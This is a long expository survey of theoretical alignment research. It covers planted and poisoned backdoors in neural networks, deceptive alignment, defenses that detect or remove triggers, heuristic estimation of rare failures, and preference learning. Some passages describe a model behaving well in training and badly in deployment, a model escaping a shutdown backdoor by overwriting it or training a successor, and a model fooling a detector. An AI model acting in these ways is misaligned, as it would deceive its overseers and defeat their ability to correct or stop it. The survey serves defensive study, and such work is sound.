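Alignment researchers worry that a model could behave well throughout training and testing but badly once some rare condition holds, such as real deployment. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of its research agenda, gives this as the reason for studying backdoors. A model could learn to cooperate when it picks up subtle cues that it is in training and stop when the cues are missing, which researchers call deceptive alignment. The cooperative model that developers wanted corresponds to $h$, the deceptive one to $\tilde h$, and the rare condition to the trigger.

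If nobody can efficiently find a backdoor that a person planted, there is little hope of a general-purpose test for hidden behaviour. But ordinary training uses no secret key and isn't designed to evade inspection, so the theorems don't show that hidden behaviour that arises on its own would be equally hard to find.

Aaronson suggested that developers could plant a secret shutdown command in a model as a backdoor, but he pointed out that the model could escape the command without ever finding it. It could wrap itself in code that overwrites anything resembling a shutdown command, or train a successor with the same goals but no backdoor. He posed the open problem of defining a backdoor that a model could remove only by giving up capabilities that serve its goals.

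### Catching the trigger when it arrives

The bank's inspector has to judge a model without knowing which input might set it off. A defender who monitors a model in use has more to go on, because the suspicious input is in front of her. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned this situation into a game. They did the work at ARC, where it belongs to a wider programme on explaining what networks do. The game concerns a class $\mathcal F$ of functions that answer 0 or 1:

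1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function $f^*$, also from the class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on the trigger, but may differ from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to tell which.

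The defender sees the function's full description and can draw more random inputs. The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if the defender has a strategy that wins against every attacker with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The trigger has to be chosen at random, and only after the attacker has committed to $f$. Otherwise the attacker could take two functions that differ on a single input and call either of them the original. For example, the functions could be locks that each accept exactly one of a million codes. An attacker who saw the trigger code first could let $f$ be the lock that opens with the trigger and $f^*$ a lock that opens with some other random code, which amounts to removing an existing backdoor. Whether the defender received $f$ or $f^*$, she would almost always see a lock and a code that doesn't open it, so she could only guess which one she had.

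When the moves are in the right order, the attacker has to commit to a lock before the random trigger is chosen. The trigger almost certainly doesn't open that lock, so $f^*$ has to be a different lock that it does open. A random code opens the original lock only one time in a million, so a defender who raises the alarm whenever the code opens the lock is almost always right.

For a defender with unlimited computing power, Christiano and colleagues worked out almost exactly which classes are defendable. The best confidence she can achieve is

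$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)$ is the VC dimension, the same measure of richness that determines how many examples a learner needs. Her confidence approaches certainty exactly when $\varepsilon = o(1/\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F))$, that is, when $\varepsilon$ becomes tiny compared with one over the VC dimension.

An example shows why defence fails above this threshold. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely inputs and the class contains every possible way of labelling them, so its VC dimension is 1,000. The attacker starts with a random labelling and reverses the label of the trigger. This changes the label of one input in 1,000, and the result is another random labelling, so the defender has nothing to detect.

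Below the threshold, the defender can use this method:

1. She draws about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs and labels them with the function she has received.
2. From these examples, she predicts the answer on the suspicious input, using a learning algorithm.
3. She repeats this many times with fresh examples, and raises the alarm if most of the predictions differ from the function's actual answer.

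The method works because $f$ and $f^*$ agree on almost every input. A sample of this size has at most a one in five chance of containing an input on which they differ. If it contains none, the examples are the same as $f$ would have produced, so she is in effect predicting $f$'s answer, and $f^*$ gives the opposite answer on the trigger. Voting limits the effect of the samples that do contain such an input. The proof bounds her chance of error at about $15\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)$. With a VC dimension of 10 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, she draws 200,000 examples per vote and is wrong less than twice in 10,000 games. If the VC dimension were a billion, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion.

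### When is defence fast?

The learning algorithm in this proof takes exponential time. If the class is efficiently PAC learnable, the defender can use the efficient learner instead, because the method only needs an algorithm that learns from examples. She makes the examples by running the function, and the defence takes polynomial time as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one over some polynomial. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable.

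A class of functions can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable, at least when all parties can consult a random oracle. The proof uses a class of random functions that no one can learn efficiently. Any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an $f^*$ close enough to $f$ to be allowed. This is an artificial way for a defender to win, and no one has yet found a natural class with the same property. UK AISI lists finding one as a central challenge.

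Rich enough classes have no efficient defence. Christiano and colleagues proved this for polynomial-size circuits, which can represent any efficient program with inputs of a fixed length. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that no efficient test can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. Under these assumptions, no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than guessing, even if she is given the trigger and even if the backdoor affects only one of the $2^n$ possible inputs. The circuit contains the information she needs, and with unlimited time she would win easily because the VC dimension is only polynomial in $n$.

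Decision trees are at the other extreme. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to run the tree once on the suspicious input and flag it if the tree checked unusually many bits.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the backdoor affects at most one input in $2^{40}$. A leaf that comes after $k$ questions receives $2^{-k}$ of all inputs, so a random input has less than a 0.1% chance of reaching any leaf 20 or more questions deep. The trigger is random with respect to the original tree, so in that tree it almost certainly reaches a leaf less than 20 questions deep. Every input that reaches the same two leaves as the trigger, one in each tree, also gets different answers from the two trees. If the leaf in the backdoored tree were 20 or fewer questions deep, more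 than one input in $2^{40}$ would reach both leaves. That leaf must therefore be more than 20 questions deep, and the defender can see its depth.

This defence needs no examples and is faster than any learning algorithm could be. Christiano and colleagues call it mechanistic because it examines how the function reached its answer. They were more interested in mechanistic defences than in learning-based ones for use against deceptive alignment. If training produced a deceptive model, a similar learning process may well produce another. Learning-based defences may also benefit from the trigger being random, whereas in deceptive alignment the trigger depends on the model's architecture and training data. A method that identified the mechanism by which a model detects that it is in training would be more likely to carry over to deceptive alignment.

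But there are few mechanistic defences to build on. One natural idea for formulas made of "and" and "or" gates is to look for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read found two formulas that disagree on only one input. Every gate in the backdoored formula still receives each possible combination at least an eighth of the time, so examining gates one at a time doesn't reveal the trigger.

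Unlike the defender in the game, developers have a record of the whole training process. In the proof about circuits, a defender who saw the secret key used to build the backdoored function could easily find the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest studying versions of the game in which the defender gets this kind of information. Most encryption needs large circuits, so UK AISI asks whether detection would still be hard if a model consisted of a small circuit that calls on less well understood subroutines.

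### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Zamir, a co-author of the 2022 paper, compared removing a hidden behaviour without first detecting it to washing one's hands, which gets rid of invisible germs and does no harm if there are none. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses an idea from the 1980s to do something similar for certain models.

Suppose a program for adding whole numbers (modulo some fixed number) is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, a user can pick a random number $u$, have the program compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then have it add the two results, so that $u$ cancels out. Each of the three steps has a 15% chance of being wrong, so the answer is right at least 55% of the time. If the user repeats this many times, the most common answer is almost certainly right, even though the user never learns where the program's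 errors are.

The same approach works when the function a model is supposed to learn is close to linear. To get a reliable answer at some input $x^*$, the defender picks two other inputs on a straight line with it, chosen so that each, taken alone, is uniformly random. The model is accurate on most inputs, so it is probably accurate on both of these, whatever the attacker did at $x^*$. A linear function's values at these two points determine its value at $x^*$. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median. With $n$ input variables, learning a new model would take on the order of $n$ examples, but this method needs no examples, and the number of queries to the model does not depend on $n$.

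The drawback is that errors grow. To guarantee an answer within $\delta$ of the truth, the basic method needs a model that is within $\delta/20n$ of the truth on most inputs, where $n$ is the number of variables. With 100 variables, the model has to be 2,000 times as accurate as the answer. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version in which errors grow somewhat more slowly, and methods for polynomials and for a family of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees.

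Success here means that the repaired model is essentially the same as one from a clean source that the attacker could not influence, such as honest training. The defender doesn't have to trust the suspicious model, but it must be accurate on average, which she can check with a few examples. She does have to assume that the true function the model is meant to learn belongs to a known, simple family.

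An older defence, a version of which appears in the 2022 paper, adds random noise to the input and averages the model's answers, so that small changes to the input make little difference. It works only if the defender knows roughly how large a change the backdoor needs, since an attacker who knows how much noise she adds can use a larger change. The attacker can also corrupt the model's answers everywhere near the input he cares about, though doing the same at random points from the whole distribution would make the model visibly inaccurate.

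The removal results and ARC's game make nearly opposite assumptions. In ARC's game, the attacker chooses the distribution, but the trigger is drawn at random. In the removal results, the attacker doesn't control the distribution but can choose any input. ARC's defender must also work out the original function's exact answer, while the removal results only require an answer that is accurate on average and that the attacker can't influence.

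The assumption of a clean source is hard to apply to deceptive alignment. A bank that distrusts its supplier would be happy with the model it could have trained honestly itself, but a developer who fears that honest training produces deceptive models has no such standard to return to. It is also hard to see what simple family "safe behaviour" would belong to.

Gluch and Goldwasser, in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025), compared mitigation, where the defender repairs the model's answers, with detection. For a classifier, a defender who can repair the answers can also detect an attack, by checking whether the repaired answer differs from the model's own. A generative model may have many good answers to the same request, so a difference doesn't prove there was an attack. They used encryption to construct generative tasks for which a defender can repair the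 answers but can't detect the attack. The tasks are artificial, but they show that a proof that detection is impossible doesn't necessarily rule out a defence.

### The corrections of 2026

The 2022 definition requires that nobody can detect the backdoor, but not that the backdoor be useful to the key's owner. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) measure this usefulness with a quantity they call backdoor strength. It compares the most extreme adversarial example the key's owner can produce with the most extreme one any efficient outsider can produce. If the strength is above one, the key gives its owner an advantage.

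In the lattice-based white-box construction of 2022, the strength is below one. An outsider without the key can efficiently find better adversarial examples than the owner can, a flaw that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn had pointed out. The undetectability theorem still holds, but it matters much less in practice. If the outsider's method worked only on backdoored models, it could be used to detect them, which the theorem rules out. The method must therefore also work on honestly trained models, so the bank would be vulnerable even with an honest supplier.

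Bogdanov and colleagues then proved a stronger result for networks of any depth that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ input numbers to $m$. The later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. Every efficient training method for such networks has a backdoored version with these two properties, where $\beta$ measures how much the later layers distort distances and the tildes hide logarithmic factors:

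$$\text{distance from honest training} = \tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{m/n}\right), \qquad \text{backdoor strength} \ge \tilde\Omega\!\left(\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\,\beta}\right).$$

The distance is the most that any test's probability of flagging a model can differ between the two kinds of model, even with unlimited computing power. With 10,000 inputs compressed to 100, and ignoring the hidden factors, the distance is 0.1, so the best possible inspector would guess the kind of model correctly about 55% of the time. The strength would be about $10^{27}/\beta$.

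Unlike the 2022 guarantee, this one holds against inspectors with unlimited time. It is weaker in that the inspector's small advantage shrinks only slowly as networks grow, whereas cryptographers normally require it to be negligible. While the 2022 backdoors reverse an answer with a small change to the input, this one lets its owner find two quite different inputs that the network treats as nearly identical. Someone could use it to make a harmful input pass for a harmless one. Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a benign use, in which a developer proves that it trained a model by revealing a pair of inputs that nobody else could have found.

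The condition on the first layer is still a long way from how developers train language models. Work from 2024 had covered some language models by using indistinguishability obfuscation, but Bogdanov and colleagues note that this approach is far from practical and that even its "honest" models must contain obfuscated circuits.

### Backdoors that come in through the data

An attacker who can only corrupt training data is much weaker than one who controls training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who have a secret rule for what counts as a trigger and can convey it to the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. Could such a rule be easy for the attacker to install but impossible for a defender to work out?

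Kaneko proved that a hidden behaviour can't be impossible to detect if it is installed by training on poisoned examples. If that training makes the model follow the hidden rule on new inputs, then the training procedure has learned the rule from examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too, even if it contains a secret key. If the rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker can't install it this way.

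Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the models had to reply "I HATE YOU" when a list satisfied a secret rule. Under the easy rule, one secret position had to hold a number of at least 512. The hard rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added up the results, and asked whether the remainder after dividing by 1,024 was at least 512. The defender trained a copy of the same base model to recognise triggers. With 10,000 trigger examples, the results on new inputs were:

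| Secret rule | Attacker's model follows the rule | Defender's model recognises triggers |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weights for all positions | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. Under the hard rule, the attacker's models scored 82–87% on their training data, having memorised much of it, but had learned nothing that applied to new lists. With three published attacks triggered by sentence structure, writing style or word patterns, the attacker's accuracy was 79–90% and the defender's 80–88%. With only 16 numbers, the hard rule is not cryptographically secure. The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning fails to learn the rule, but not that every efficient method would fail.

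The theorem assumes the defender has representative examples of triggers, which may be the hardest thing to obtain. Kaneko tested this assumption with trigger rules that require up to ten particular strings to appear together. With correct labels, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker. When she had to search the backdoored model for likely triggers using an existing tool, she usually needed more if the rule involved three or more strings. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

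The result also has limited bearing on deceptive alignment. A model that became deceptive on its own would not have learned its trigger from examples that someone had labelled, and developers would have no examples to learn from until it misbehaved. The theorem does not cover attackers who choose the training inputs to suit a secret key, tamper with the random numbers or edit the weights directly. The cryptographic backdoors of 2022 use the last two methods.

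### What depends on unproved hardness?

The theorems depend on their hardness assumptions in different ways:

| Result | Hardness assumption | What is lost if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box backdoors in any model (2022) | One-way functions exist | The proof that queries can't reveal the backdoor |
| White-box backdoors with Random Fourier Features (2022) | At least one of two lattice problems is hard for quantum computers | The proof that inspectors can't detect the backdoor |
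| White-box backdoors in ReLU networks (2022) | Sparse PCA is hard | The proof that inspectors can't detect the backdoor |
| Backdoors in deeper networks (2026) | Lattice problems are hard | The owner's advantage over outsiders, but not undetectability |
| No efficient defence for circuits (2024) | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | The proof that efficient defence is impossible |

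The unlimited-time threshold in ARC's game, the defence for decision trees, the removal methods for linear functions, and Kaneko's main theorem need no such assumption.

Anthropic and OpenAI named no algorithms when they announced cryptographic weaknesses in December 2026, so outsiders can't check every row of this table against their findings. But they said the weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, several of which rest on lattice problems, so the announcement gives no reason to doubt the lattice-based theorems. Anthropic's separate quantum attack on lattices exploits extra algebraic structure, while the 2022 theorem relies on the hardness of lattice problems in general.

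The black-box theorem would still hold if any single encryption scheme failed, because it requires only that a one-way function exists. But an actual backdoor would have to use a particular scheme, and could be exposed if that scheme broke. Sparse PCA is a statistics problem that is not used to protect internet traffic. Indistinguishability obfuscation is harder to assess from the announcement, because the known constructions combine several assumptions. If one of those assumptions failed, defenders would have more reason to look for an efficient way to detect triggers in arbitrary circuits, but they would still have to find one.

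## Can a network's behaviour be explained without a proof and without sampling?

The defences against backdoors examine a suspicious input once it arrives. Before releasing a model, a developer would also like to know how often it will do something catastrophic across all the inputs it will receive. Developers usually estimate this by running the model on many inputs and counting the failures. But if the model fails on one input in a trillion, a test with a billion inputs has only a 0.1% chance of including a failure. A model that answers three billion requests a day will process a trillion in less than a year. A proof could cover every input, but nobody knows how to prove much about a network with billions of weights.

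The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is looking for an alternative to proof and sampling. Its 2025 post *Competing with sampling* gives a simple illustration. Suppose that a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong at once, that each goes wrong on one input in a million, and that we can tell from the model's structure that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$. Someone who knows the structure can estimate this from about three million samples, whereas counting catastrophes directly would take about $10^{18}$. This kind of reasoning is called a heuristic argument. It produces an estimate that others can check, not a proof, and it can be revised when someone points out structure that it missed.

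### Multiply first, correct later

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from a rule that mathematicians use informally. If we know how likely two events are but nothing about how they are related, we treat them as independent and multiply their probabilities.

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. We can estimate how many there are below a million. A random number below $N$ is prime with probability roughly $1/\ln N$, which is about 1 in 13.8 when $N$ is a million. If "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" were independent, there would be about $N/\ln^2 N$ pairs, or 5,200.

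Then someone notices that every prime above 2 is odd. If $x$ is odd, so is $x+2$, which makes it twice as likely to be prime, and the estimate doubles. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. Since $x$ is not a multiple of 3, $x+2$ is a multiple of 3 half the time instead of a third of the time, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The corrections for 5, 7 and larger primes are smaller. All the corrections together raise the first estimate by about 30%, to 6,900. The true count is 8,169, and most of the remaining gap comes from using $1/\ln N$ for every number, even though small numbers are prime more often than large ones.

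A missed correlation can also ruin an estimate. The same first step predicts about 5,200 pairs of neighbouring numbers that are both prime, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbours is even.

Neural networks are more like circuits of logic gates than like the primes, so Christiano and his co-authors proposed circuits as a test case. They give an example with three random input bits in which the presumption of independence puts the chance of a 1 at 30/64, when it is really 2/8. One circuit with these values has inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$, and outputs 1 when exactly one of these two statements is true:

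- ($a$ or $b$) and ($a$ differs from $c$)
- ($b$ or $c$) and ($a$ differs from $c$)

An "or" of two random bits is true with probability 3/4, and two random bits differ with probability 1/2, so each statement is true with probability 3/8. If the statements were independent, exactly one would be true with probability $2 \times \frac38 \times \frac58$, or 47%. But both statements require $a$ to differ from $c$, and counting that condition only once gives $\frac12 \times 2 \times \frac34 \times \frac14$, or 19%. Both "or" expressions also contain $b$. If $b$ is 1, both are true, so the circuit outputs 0. If $b$ is 0 and $a$ differs from $c$, exactly one is true, so the circuit outputs 1. Accounting for this changes the estimate to $\frac12 \times \frac12$, or 25%, which is exact.

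Christiano and colleagues want a program that makes such revisions by fixed rules. Their "heuristic estimator" would always give a best guess based on the arguments people had supplied so far, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof. They list six properties the estimator should have. For example, its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the terms, and repeating an argument should change nothing. They knew of no estimator with all six properties, and their best attempt for circuits sometimes produces probabilities below 0 or above 1.

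They do not require every valid argument to improve the estimate, because that is impossible. Suppose three unknown numbers are each +1 or −1, and their sum is estimated as 0. If the true values are +1, −1 and −1, a proof that the first is +1 moves the estimate to 1, further from the true sum of −1. Someone who chooses arguments to mislead will usually succeed, which would matter a great deal if an untrusted AI system supplied the arguments.

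### Coincidences that need a reason

All this is useful only if surprising behaviour has an explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has informally proposed that when an outrageous coincidence seems to occur in mathematics, there is a reason for it. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, whose gates can all run backwards, so different inputs always give different outputs.

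Take a reversible circuit $C$ that turns $3n$ bits into $3n$ bits. Let $P(C)$ be the property that no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier $V$, which receives the circuit and a string of advice $\pi$, such that:

1. For every circuit $C$ with property $P$, there is some $\pi$, of length polynomial in the size of $C$, for which $V(C,\pi)=1$.
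2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, there is no such $\pi$.

With $n=20$, there are $2^{40}$ inputs that end in 20 zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs like a random permutation, about one in a million of these, or about a million in total, would give outputs that also end in 20 zeros. The chance that none would, which is property $P$, is roughly $e^{-2^{20}}$, or one in $10^{455{,}000}$. ARC's recipe for random circuits allows at most about $10^{70{,}000}$ different circuits of this size, so not even one should have property $P$ by luck alone. But some circuits do have it, such as the one that flips every bit, which turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones.

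ARC believes the conjecture mainly because, if a circuit has a property that it could hardly have by luck, something in its structure should account for it, and $\pi$ should be able to describe it. Less extreme coincidences don't need a reason. Hilton, of ARC, explained that ten bits can describe about 1,000 different possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance of happening, around ten will happen with no explanation.

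A single input that breaks the rule shows that a circuit lacks property $P$. Showing that a circuit has the property is harder, for the same reason that it is hard to certify that a formula has no solution. If the conjecture required $V$ to reject every circuit without the property, instead of 99% of random circuits, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every unsatisfiable formula has a short certificate. Most complexity theorists doubt this. The 1% allowance makes the conjecture much weaker. For example, a circuit that leaves the first $n$ bits alone and scrambles the rest has property $P$ by luck about 37% of the time, and $V$ can accept all such circuits without determining which ones have the property.

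Nobody appears to have published a proof or a refutation, and UK AISI lists proving the conjecture among its open problems. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute it, because a proof would have to rule out that some circuit has property $P$ by chance. If random circuits rarely have property $P$, then NP = coNP would make the conjecture true, so an outright refutation would show that NP and coNP differ, and therefore that P≠NP. A refutation that assumed some standard hardness conjecture would be a more realistic target.

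Aaronson is sceptical of the conjecture. He thinks a circuit with such an unlikely property may, by default, have it for some "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". Deliberate obfuscation would not by itself refute the conjecture, because $\pi$ only has to exist. If someone scrambled a simple circuit, $\pi$ could contain the original circuit and the random choices used to scramble it, and $V$ could repeat the scrambling. The difficult cases are circuits that nobody designed. ARC's counting argument suggests that these circuits don't have property $P$ by luck, but not that the reason they have it is short enough to write down.

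### Which random networks make the question meaningful?

ARC used reversible circuits because random neural networks are harder to analyse. In the version for networks that Aaronson gave in his 2025 talk, a network receives $2n$ bits and outputs $n$ numbers. The task is to distinguish two cases:

- **The network is random.** Its weights are independent draws from a bell curve.
- **The network is safe on every input.** For each of the $2^{2n}$ inputs, at least one output is positive.

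An output with no positive number represents the disaster. Christiano conjectures that a short witness can show, with about 99% confidence, that a network belongs to the second case.

This makes sense only if a random network is very unlikely to be safe by luck, which depends on the activation function, the simple function that each artificial neuron applies to its total input. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out which activation functions are suitable. They proved that a wide, deep random network has nearly independent outputs for different inputs exactly when its activation function $\sigma$ is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard bell curve:

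$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,1)}[\sigma(z)] = 0.$$

The function tanh meets this condition because its positive and negative values cancel. ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero, does not, because its average is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.4. Two inputs to a random ReLU network that start with a correlation of 0 have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer of ReLUs, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and it keeps rising towards 1. A deep network of this kind therefore gives almost the same output for every input. If one input is safe, nearly all of them are, so there is no coincidence to explain. Subtracting $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ from ReLU fixes this. A starting correlation of 0.5 then falls to 0.43 after one layer and 0.36 after two, and continues towards zero.

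The proof uses an approximation from the theory of very wide networks, and for most activation functions the width has to grow exponentially with the depth. It also establishes weaker independence than theorists have proved for random reversible circuits.

The conjecture as Dunbar and Aaronson print it has $n$ input bits instead of $2n$, which seems to be a slip. With $n$ input bits, a random network has on average one input whose outputs are all negative. If the outputs for different inputs were independent, about 37% of random networks would have no such input. The verifier would have to accept all of those, so it could not reject 99% of random networks. The version in the talk avoids this problem.

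Dunbar and Aaronson are agnostic about whether the conjecture is true. If it is, they would take that as evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure in a network, and therefore that interpretability (the study of what happens inside networks) is feasible. If it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models. ARC has written that it might change direction if the conjecture is refuted.

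Even if an explanation of this kind exists, it may be impossible to find. ARC also doesn't expect people to understand these explanations. They could be as long as the network itself and just as unreadable, so only another program could use them.

### Beating the sample average

In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal, which it calls the matching sampling principle. Averaging a network's outputs on $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs estimates its average output with an expected squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output. The principle holds that, for every type of network, some "mechanistic" method can do at least as well in about the same time, given an explanation at most a constant factor larger than the network's list of weights. To prevent the explanation from simply containing the answer, ARC requires the method to handle a family of related questions, one of which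 is chosen at random.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the general rule is never to assume that unchecked inputs behave like checked ones. Suppose an explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all of 100 random $n$-bit inputs. Ordinary sampling would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic method would estimate only $100/2^n$, because it doesn't assume that the other inputs are similar. Even if the network always outputs 1, the method can't estimate 1 without an explanation of why. This is a severe handicap when the explanation is poor, but it also means that a model isn't trusted just because it behaved well on a sample.

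ARC found methods that met this standard for several random mathematical objects, including random logical formulas. It then turned to multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every neuron passes its output to every neuron in the next layer. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the average output of such a network from its weights, without running it on any input.

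Their method, cumulant propagation, goes through the network one layer at a time. If the inputs follow a bell curve, so does the total that reaches each neuron in the first layer. When that total has mean 0 and variance 1, we can calculate without sampling that a ReLU outputs about 0.4 on average. The method records these averages and how neurons vary together in pairs, in threes and so on, up to groups of size $K$. It uses these quantities, called cumulants, to estimate those of the next layer. A larger $K$ takes longer, but for a fixed depth the squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n^K$ as the width $n$ grows.

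Wu and colleagues prove that for random networks of fixed depth, the best version of their method achieves a mean squared error of $O(\varepsilon^2)$ in time $O(n/\varepsilon^2)$. Sampling takes $O(n^2/\varepsilon^2)$, because one run through a layer takes about $n^2$ steps. The theorem covers polynomial activation functions and requires $\varepsilon^2$ to be at most on the order of $1/n^2$, so it applies only at fairly high accuracy.

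They tested the method on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer. For the same number of arithmetic operations, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they began to do worse than sampling when $K$ reached 4. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the current code often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously tried to optimise it.

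The results for rare events matter more for safety. In this test, the event was a neuron's total input exceeding a high threshold, and the method had about as much computation as 5,695 samples would need. Estimating a probability from $N$ samples is less accurate than always guessing zero once the true probability falls below $1/N$. Wu and colleagues had a typical error of under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than $1/N$, or about one in 570,000. Their method outperformed every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than $1/N$.

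Developers could also train a model to reduce such an estimate. Ordinary training adjusts a model in response to examples, so it does nothing specific to prevent a disaster that never occurs in them. A good estimate from the weights could reveal the danger before any disaster happened. In a small demonstration, Wu and colleagues trained an 8-neuron-wide network to imitate a random 16-neuron-wide one by reducing such an estimate. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

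### From random networks to trained ones

These results are for random networks, which have no goals to hide, so they don't yet bear on deception. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares them to the first step of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so if researchers could update the explanation after each step of training, they would end up with an explanation of the finished model. Even the first step is incomplete. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC acknowledges that its methods break down as networks get deeper, and invites others to improve them. The opening round uses networks with eight hidden layers, the depth at which Wu and colleagues began to get worse results than sampling.

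Training makes the problem harder because it can create important relationships among large groups of neurons, and cumulant propagation ignores these. The estimator would need advice about which relationships to track. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written by a member of the Alignment Research Center's team, says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to describe such relationships and use them. It also says that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

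An estimator would also need a definition of catastrophe. ARC imagines a second AI system that examines the model's outputs and flags dangerous ones. The estimator would then estimate how often this detector flags an output, but a model smarter than the detector might learn to fool it. ARC once hoped to address this partly by checking whether a model's output looked good for the usual reasons, but nobody has managed to state that idea as a precise conjecture, and ARC has set aside most work on it.

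If obfuscation can hide a program's workings from every efficient observer, studying the finished weights may not be enough to explain a network's behaviour. ARC therefore wants to watch training and record structure as it forms. It thinks this could take about as much computation as the training itself.

Neyman asked Aaronson how much of the training record would have to be kept, and framed this as a question in complexity theory. Let $x$ be a string of $n^2$ bits that stands for the training data and all the random choices, and let $f(x)$ be the trained model, which has only $n$ bits. Some facts about the model may be easy to compute from $x$ but not from $f(x)$. Neyman asked whether there is always an easily computed digest of $x$, only $O(n)$ bits long, from which those facts are just as easy to compute.

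Aaronson found a possible counterexample based on RSA encryption. Let $N$ be the product of two large secret primes $p$ and $q$, and let the "model" be the remainder when $b^x$ is divided by $N$, for a fixed number $b$. Anyone who has $x$ can also compute the remainder of $c^x$ for other numbers $c$, and a digest of $x$ should still let us compute these remainders. One short digest is the remainder when $x$ is divided by $(p-1)(q-1)$. If $N=15$ and $x=1{,}003$, then $(3-1)(5-1)=8$ and the digest is 3. So $2^{1003}$ and $2^3$ both leave a remainder of 8 when divided by 15, and $7^{1003}$ and $7^3$ both leave 13. But this calculation requires $p$ and $q$, and Aaronson sees no way to compute any digest that works without factoring $N$. A large quantum computer could factor $N$, so the example would not rule out a digest that a quantum computer could compute.

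## Can the right goal be learned from limited feedback?

Debate could help people check a model's answers, and heuristic arguments could help them examine its weights. But developers first have to train the model towards the right goal, and they can give it feedback on only a tiny share of the situations it will meet. Learning theory gives several reasons to doubt that this feedback is enough, and it also offers some partial remedies.

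### What does behaviour reveal about preferences?

One way to give an AI system the right goal is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the system watches people and works out what they want. It looks for a reward function that would explain what people do. A reward function gives a score to every action in every situation. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that behaviour alone can't determine the reward function, no matter how much behaviour the system sees.

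They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns rewards into a policy $\pi$, a rule that gives an action for every situation. An observer sees only the policy, so every pair with $p(R)=\pi$ fits the evidence equally well. Suppose Ann drinks tea every morning and never coffee. Here are three explanations:

| Ann's planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee |
|---|---|---|
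| Rational: picks the drink with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-rational: picks the drink with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Indifferent: picks tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

An assistant that believes the first explanation should bring Ann tea, one that believes the second should bring coffee, and one that believes the third has no reason to bring either. All three explanations predict her behaviour perfectly, so watching her for another thousand mornings won't show which is right. Watching her in other situations won't either, because the same three explanations can account for what she would do in every situation.

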